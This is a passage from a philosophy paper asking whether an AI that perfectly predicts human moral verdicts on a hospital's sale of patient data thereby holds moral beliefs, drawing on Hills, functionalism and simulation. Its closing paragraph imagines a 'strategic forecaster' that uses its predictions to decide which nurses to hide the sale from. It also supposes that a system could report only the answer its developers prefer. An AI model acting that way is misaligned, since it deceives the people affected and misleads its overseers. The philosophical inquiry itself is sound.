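Hills's account of moral understanding shows what the perfect predictor would have without deferring. On this account, someone understands why an act is wrong if she judges that it is wrong, judges correctly what makes it wrong, and has six abilities. She can follow someone else's explanation and give one in her own words. She can also infer the verdict from the reasons and the reasons from the verdict, and do both in similar cases.

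The clerk who took the nurse's word judges that the sale is wrong, but may have few of the abilities. The perfect predictor, if it can also predict people's explanations, can produce everything that someone with those abilities could. It can say which reasons people will accept for condemning the sale and what they will conclude about a similar one. But it may not itself judge the sale to be wrong, so only the clerk certainly has a moral belief, even though the predictor would be much more impressive in conversation.

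*Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* rejects Hills's list. It argues that moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills can't explain why first-person experience matters so much to achieving it. If experience does matter, an AI system might have to keep deferring to people on some subjects, such as what it is like to learn that a stranger has read your medical records, though it could still hold beliefs about those subjects on trust.

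In a later paper, *Moral Testimony: Transmission versus Propagation* (2019), Hills distinguishes two ways to teach someone a moral truth. In transmission, the learner takes the teacher's word and gains second-hand knowledge, while in propagation she gains first-hand knowledge. This suggests a similar difference between ways of training AI systems. Thousands of acts labeled "wrong" or "acceptable" give a system only other people's verdicts, while examples of people working out why an act is wrong might help it work that out for itself. Those examples could also make it better at predicting people's arguments, so we couldn't tell what it had learned from the type of training alone.

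### Running the judge's reasoning

One way to predict what a conscientious nurse will say about the sale is to take on her information and concerns, work out what to think, and then attribute the result to her. Chess players do something similar when they look for their opponent's best move. If people's moral reasoning is complicated enough, there may be no shortcut that correctly predicts every person's verdict on every new case. The perfect predictor might then have to simulate the people it predicts by running something very like their reasoning.

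A good enough simulation of the nurse would contain a state that responds to the missing consent and leads to the conclusion that the hospital should compensate its patients. By the functionalist standards in the earlier sections, that state looks like a belief that the sale was wrong. So a perfect predictor would seem to have moral beliefs, because it can't predict perfectly without them.

To predict the finance director's verdict, the system would also have to run the reasoning that leads him to call the sale justified. If 600 people will condemn the sale and 400 will defend it, the system would run 1,000 pieces of reasoning with conflicting conclusions. Those conclusions can't all be the system's own verdict, and nothing in the simulations themselves makes one of them the system's own.

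Functionalists can explain why the simulated nurse's belief isn't automatically the system's. The belief leads to conclusions about compensation within the simulation, but outside it leads only to a prediction that the nurse will say "wrong". Similarly, a chess player can work out that her opponent should take her rook without wanting to lose it, and the lawyer in the opening section kept his supposition separate from his own opinion.

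The belief might instead belong to the simulated nurse. This is implausible if the simulation lasts only a moment and covers one judgment, because there is hardly anyone there to hold the belief. It is more plausible if the simulated nurse has memories and plans and lasts for weeks, like the characters that Keeling and Street regard as possible minds. In that case the machine would contain moral beliefs without having them, much as a hospital building contains the beliefs of its staff.

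Simulation can also draw on the predictor's own opinion. People often guess what someone else will think by asking what they think themselves and then adjusting for the differences. If the perfect predictor worked like this, it would first reach its own verdict on the sale, then adjust for the director's bonus or the public's ignorance. Its forecasts would be evidence that it has moral beliefs, because it would use those beliefs to make the forecasts.

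Researchers could look for such a starting point. Suppose a system predicts that 90% of nurses, 60% of the public and 30% of the hospital's investors will condemn the sale. Suppose the researchers then weaken one internal state that seems to represent the sale as wrong, and all three forecasts fall. If the forecasts depended on separate simulations with nothing in common, weakening a state in one of them would change only that simulation's forecast.

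A shared state might still be only a template of an average judge's verdicts, which the system adjusts for each audience. The researchers could check, as in the earlier tests, whether weakening the state also changes the system's own choices and its views on compensation. If only the forecasts change, the state represents the average judge's opinion rather than the system's own.

Pock, Ye and Moore (2023) argue in *LLMs grasp morality in concept* that language models grasp morality before developers do anything to align them with human values, which sounds close to saying that predictors already have moral beliefs. On their theory, the concept of fairness is a network of links to other ideas, such as impartiality and the idea that effort deserves reward. A society has its own network of this kind, full of contradictions and shaped by old conflicts. They regard the body of all text as a good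 model of that network, and a language model as a small-scale copy of it. The copy is only as good as the text, so it may leave out cultures that pass on their traditions mainly by word of mouth.

Grasping morality "in concept", in Pock and colleagues' sense, is different from having moral beliefs. They contrast it with adopting particular values, which they call content. They also say that language models simulate agents fairly well without being coherent agents themselves, and that no single coherent agent could hope to understand a whole society's meanings. A model that grasps fairness in this sense has learned both the nurse's idea of it and the finance director's without siding with either.

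Their treatment of moral mistakes supports the same conclusion. They imagine a model like Delphi whose answer is that there is nothing wrong with helping a friend spread fake news. They suggest that we might read this answer as revealing a system of moral meaning that really exists in society, instead of immediately correcting the model. That is a sensible way to read a prediction of what people will say, but if the answer were the model's own verdict, we would also want to know whether it was true.

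Pock and colleagues worry that post-training removes the many moral systems inside a model and leaves only its developers' values. This may well be a loss for anyone who wants to study human morality through language models. But believing that the sale was wrong means rejecting the view that it was permissible, so a system with moral beliefs needs some narrowing of this kind. It can still represent the views it rejects, as the anthropologist does. Narrowing what the system *says* isn't enough, since it might keep simulating everyone and only report the answer its developers prefer.

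A simulated verdict becomes the system's own only if the system also uses that verdict outside the simulation, in its own reasoning and choices. The strategic forecaster never does this. Before every sale of patients' data, it could perfectly simulate a conscientious nurse, follow her reasoning from the missing consent to the conclusion that the sale is wrong, and then use its prediction of her verdict only to decide which nurses to hide the sale from.
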